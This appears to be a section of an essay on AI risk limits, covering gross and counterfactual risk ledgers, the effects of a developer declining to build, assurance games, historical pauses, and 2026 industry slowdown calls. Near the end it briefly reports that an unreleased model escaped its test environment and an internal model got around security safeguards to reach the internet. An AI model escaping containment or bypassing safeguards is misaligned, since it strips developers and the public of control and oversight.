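A regulator needs counterfactual estimates to predict what its decisions will achieve, but these estimates are too easy to inflate for it to count them against a shared limit. The regulator could therefore keep two ledgers. The first would list each developer's gross risk and any hazard that several developers share, and the total would have to stay under the limit. The regulator would not lower any entry because of what a rival might otherwise have done. The second ledger would record counterfactual estimates for a particular decision, along with the baseline, the period they cover and the range of uncertainty.

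For the five similar developers, the gross ledger shows that the industry has to remove about 1.5 points of risk. The counterfactual ledger shows that closing one company while leaving the others free to expand would remove only 0.05 points, so the regulator should restrict all five at once. With the unguarded models, the gross ledger rules out all five, and the counterfactual estimates show that adding safeguards to four would achieve nothing while the fifth stayed available. A common deadline for all five would solve this. In both cases, one company's absence changes little, which is a reason for joint action rather than for exempting that company.

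The counterfactual ledger could also help a regulator choose between two applicants for the last of the risk allowed under the limit, or decide which foreign developers most need to join the agreement. If companies outside the limit would build almost everything that it stopped a government's own developers from building, the government might decide to allow its developers more risk. It should then raise the limit openly, rather than keep it at 1% and record less risk for each developer, so that the public can see how much risk the government has accepted.

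Developers could still use this second ledger to make replaceability arguments, since every one of them would ask for an exception. But each exception would add its full risk to the gross ledger, so ten exceptions of 0.1 percentage points each would add a full percentage point. If developers were charged only for the difference they make, that risk might never be recorded.

The ledgers should also treat missing information differently than a system for assigning blame would. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an agent should not receive more blame just because the assessor is uncertain how it behaves. That principle is fair for punishment, but under a risk limit it would let a company lower its charge by withholding information.

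Some companies already report parts of both ledgers. The closest match to the gross ledger is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which requires the company to acknowledge absolute risk in its risk reports. But the policy does not require a probability, and nobody adds Anthropic's risk to that of other developers or compares the total with a limit. Anthropic writes that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and it recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. A third party with that role could keep the gross ledger if it also had the power to stop developers that exceeded the limit.

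OpenAI's duty to announce when it weakens safeguards because of a rival would provide information about the difference it makes to risk, but not about the total risk it creates. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify deploying a model by citing "marginal risk increases relative to competitors", and the company says it assesses risk "holistically" without specifying a method. All twelve companies in that review scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk they would tolerate.

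A regulator that opened a gross ledger today would therefore have very few usable probabilities to enter. Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. The gross ledger could likewise begin as a list of every model that crosses a dangerous threshold and the safeguards on each. A regulator that required safeguards on every such model could use that list to reject all five unguarded models without knowing whether the chance of an attack was 2% or 0.4%.

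## What a developer can change by declining to build

A substitution rate measures what rivals would supply if a developer stopped, but not how people would react to the refusal. A refusal has expressive value if it is a way to avoid taking part in something wrong, whatever the consequences. It has norm-setting value if it changes what staff, rivals and the public consider acceptable, and coordination value if it makes it easier for other developers to stop too.

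Norm-setting and coordination can lower the total risk, so a full estimate of a developer's counterfactual contribution has to include them. The estimate should leave out expressive value, because that value doesn't depend on results.

### Leaving the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team helping to build the atomic bomb. He feared German scientists were building one, and he thought the Allies needed their own to deter Hitler from using it. This "better us" argument depended on what a rival was doing. Late in 1944 the head of the British team, James Chadwick, told him the Germans had given up. Rotblat asked to leave and was gone by Christmas. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

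His departure did not delay the bomb. Thousands of people were working on it, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following August. It also did not change his colleagues' minds, because he had agreed not to tell them why he was leaving. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and the official reason for his departure was concern for his wife in Poland.

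At the time, the refusal had expressive value and almost no other effect. Thomas Hill argued in *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* (1979) that people can have good reason to dissociate themselves from a wrong even when protest is futile, a view close to Williams's defence of integrity. Rotblat's refusal may also have helped him later. In 1957 he co-founded the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and in 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them. He could campaign without the hypocrisy that Glover warned about, though his decades of work probably mattered more than the way he left Los Alamos.

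Fear of a German bomb brought many scientists to Los Alamos. Joseph Rotblat left when that fear proved unfounded, but the others stayed. He later wrote that some were curious whether the bomb would work and others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. A developer that cites a reckless rival today should say in advance what news about that rival would make it stop.

Expressive value is a weak reason to stop if stopping makes a catastrophe more likely. In one version of the worked example, a developer's presence lowered total risk by 0.175 percentage points a year. If a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, leaving would mean 175,000 more deaths a year in expectation, far too many to justify leaving on expressive grounds. But a developer that makes the "no difference" argument cannot raise this objection, because its argument implies that leaving would not increase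 the risk. Even a modest expressive reason could then decide the question, unless the developer can point to benefits that would be lost.

### Setting an example

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news, and it hoped to start a discussion about what researchers should publish. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

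In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model but described how it worked, so other people could train their own version. Two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size that August, before OpenAI released its own. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months.

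Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, tried to copy GPT-2 and planned to publish the result. After talking to OpenAI, he decided not to, because he thought researchers would need norms of caution before somebody built something truly dangerous. A simple estimate of replaceability would have treated his release as certain. But withholding the model could work only as long as everyone able to copy it held back, and Gokaslan and Cohen published their own copy.

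Amodei describes a less public way of setting norms. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, but the evidence is his own recollection. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some recruits may name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much the practice matters.

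A company that stopped building frontier models would have fewer jobs to offer, and so less influence of this kind. This is a good reason to think that some norms can be set only by companies that build such models. But Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Amodei accepts that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Anyone who believes that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices can't also treat the rivals' conduct as fixed, and has to explain why they wouldn't try to match Anthropic's speed too.

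### Two games

Whether one developer's refusal helps others to stop depends on what the others want. Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to stop or continue. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B. All the numbers are invented. In a prisoner's dilemma, they might look like this:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
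| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. Whatever B does, A gains a point by continuing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped.

Now suppose both companies come to believe that the technology endangers them too, and that one developer's system is enough to do all the damage. Each loses 2 points unless both stop, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game:

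| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A continues | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

A now prefers to do whatever B does. By stopping, A gives up 1 point for certain but avoids losing 2 points if B also stops, so A should stop if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to stop. If the danger made each company lose 10 points instead of 2, a chance of just over 10% would be enough.

Assurance is harder to get when there are more developers. If A has four rivals and each is 80% likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all four stop is only 41%. A's reason for waiting also depends on assuming that B's system would do all the damage by itself. If each developer that continued added 2 points of damage of its own, A would do better to stop regardless of B's choice.

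Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. Both games fit this description. To tell them apart, we would need to know what a developer would do if its rivals had verifiably stopped. Its public support for a general slowdown does not show this, because in both games each company wants the other to stop.

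B may also prefer racing to having both companies stop, perhaps because it expects to win and doubts the danger. In that case, A's example and promises won't change B's decision, and only outside force, such as a law or a restriction on chips, will stop B.

### Promising to stop if others do

A conditional commitment is a promise to stop once named rivals have stopped or made the same promise. A developer gives up much less by making one than by stopping alone. In an assurance game the promise is believable, because A has no reason to continue once B has stopped. The companies mainly need a way to check on each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would gain a point by breaking its promise, so the agreement also needs a penalty of more than one point.

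Such promises can fail because the condition is too demanding. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Several have not, so the treaty has never come into force. Promises can also fail because the condition is vague. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did, and to help that project instead. A company can always doubt that its rival fits this description, as OpenAI's founders doubted Google.

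Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that AI research pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. Development would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Pausing before China does makes the offer of an agreement more believable, and being ready to resume limits the loss if China continues.

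Biologists have successfully paused research together. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment after colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. The signatories, who included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, the developers of the main technique, promised to put off this work too.

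As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied with the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to replace it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The following year the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules binding on the researchers it funded.

The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments had several advantages that a pause in AI would lack. It lasted about seven months and covered a few experiments that only a small number of laboratories could do. Most of these laboratories relied on public money, and few companies had a stake in the work. The scientists would also have been among the first people infected by anything that escaped, which gave each of them a personal reason to want everyone to stop. The feared harms did not appear later, and regulators relaxed the rules. The case is good evidence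 that competitors can stop together, but not that stopping prevented a disaster.

In 2022, Anthropic had a working version of Claude months before ChatGPT appeared but did not release it, partly because it feared starting a race. The public did not know about the model, so withholding it put no pressure on OpenAI, and Anthropic did not ask its rivals for anything in return. ChatGPT then set off the race anyway. Anthropic's decision may have delayed it by several months, but it did not set a norm or help anyone else hold back. Amodei told Time magazine in 2024 that he suspected the decision had been right, though he did not think it was clear-cut.

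### Whether a pause by one company would backfire

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, Karnofsky argued that a pause by one company would probably do more harm than good. He did not think the situation was a prisoner's dilemma. He expected some companies not far behind the frontier to see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, and to find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

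Karnofsky also thought the evidence of danger was too unclear to convince most people, and he expected this to last for a long time. A company that stopped would therefore seem to be raising a false alarm. It would also give up a useful position, because a proposal that everyone stop is more credible when it comes from a company that is ahead. He accepted that a unilateral pause might be right in other circumstances.

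Some critics of Anthropic reply that he underestimates how alarming such a step would be. Companies almost never close a business worth billions of dollars for ethical reasons, let alone because the business might cause human extinction. If a leading developer did so, its rivals' employees would have to ask themselves whether the developer was right, and their friends would ask them too. Governments would find it hard to dismiss the decision as marketing.

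No frontier developer has ever declined to build, so neither side has direct evidence of the effects. The two sides are also partly discussing different acts, pausing and closing. A company that pauses can return, whereas one that closes sends a stronger signal but gives up most of its later influence.

A developer's closure can lower expected risk even if it is unlikely to provoke a strong political reaction. Suppose a developer has a gross risk of 0.5 percentage points a year and its rivals create another 1.5, for a total of 2. If it closes, and rivals replace 90% of its work with systems 1.5 times as risky, the total rises to about 2.18. But if the closure frightened governments into halving the rivals' risk, the total would fall to about 1.09. On these invented figures, closing lowers expected risk if the chance of this reaction is above 16%. If governments would cut the risk by only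 a tenth, the chance would have to be above 80%. Karnofsky could reply that a warning that governments ignored would make later regulation less likely, which would raise both thresholds.

His argument about unclear evidence is weaker now than when he made it. Since then, models from several companies have broken into real systems, and many of those companies' employees have asked for a way to slow down, so people would probably take a pause more seriously today. These events don't affect his worry about rivals that simply want to win.

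### The slowdown calls of 2026

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if this ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories did not offer to stop work. According to Axios, they said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. But the statement probably made coordination somewhat easier, because employees could see how many people at rival companies shared their concern. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording.

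On September 12, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted independent evaluators inside every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, who could make conditional commitments easier to trust by checking whether a company was keeping its promises. He added that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

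Amodei's rivals responded quickly. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. But crediting Amodei with changing their minds would be a mistake. The day before, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) had reported that Altman was already discussing a voluntary pause with rival labs as a possibility. The chief executives had all seen the same break-ins and rapid progress that summer.

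Politicians were slower to act, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". On November 30 Amodei published a second essay asking Congress for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous training or releases. On the same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

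David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected in September, asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). In November he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford the new rules but smaller competitors could not. He argued that the costs would be especially unsuitable for the many small custom models that businesses use.

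The cost to small companies is a problem, but lawmakers could largely avoid it by applying the rules only to the most capable models. A rule that benefits large companies can also still reduce risk. The September objection is harder to answer. A company in an assurance game, which would slow down if others did, can reply that slowing alone would achieve little, but so can a company that has no intention of slowing. Only a sacrifice would distinguish them. Karpf (2026) raised a similar doubt in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, where he asked whether the industry should regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race. A leader keeps its lead if everyone slows equally, so its proposal to do so is more convincing if it first gives up some of that lead.

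Two companies have paused or delayed training, to their own disadvantage. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions a delay in September after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. These accounts may describe some of the same events.

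In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also began moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on improving future ones.

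Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. At the rate of 0.5 percentage points of risk a year used in the earlier example, that avoids about 0.003 points. He expects the 14-day wait to do more. If it stayed in place throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These model results are uncertain, but they suggest that the size of a company's sacrifice is a poor guide to how much risk it removes directly. Most of the value of the six-week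 delay would have to come from its effect on other people.

The events of 2026 count against the claim that rivals' conduct is fixed. Within a few months, the heads of competing companies publicly supported limits that most of the industry had resisted, and two of the companies interrupted their training. Yet there is little sign that one company stopped because another had. OpenAI paused because of its own security failures, and by mid-November OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released stronger models. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman proposed limits, still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

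Anthropic's delay is a small test of Karnofsky's prediction. If OpenAI or Google speeds up its own training before January, or recruits investors and staff by pointing to Anthropic's pause, he will have been right about at least one close rival. If either announces a similar delay without having had a security failure of its own, that will be the first good evidence that one frontier developer's restraint can lead another to hold back.
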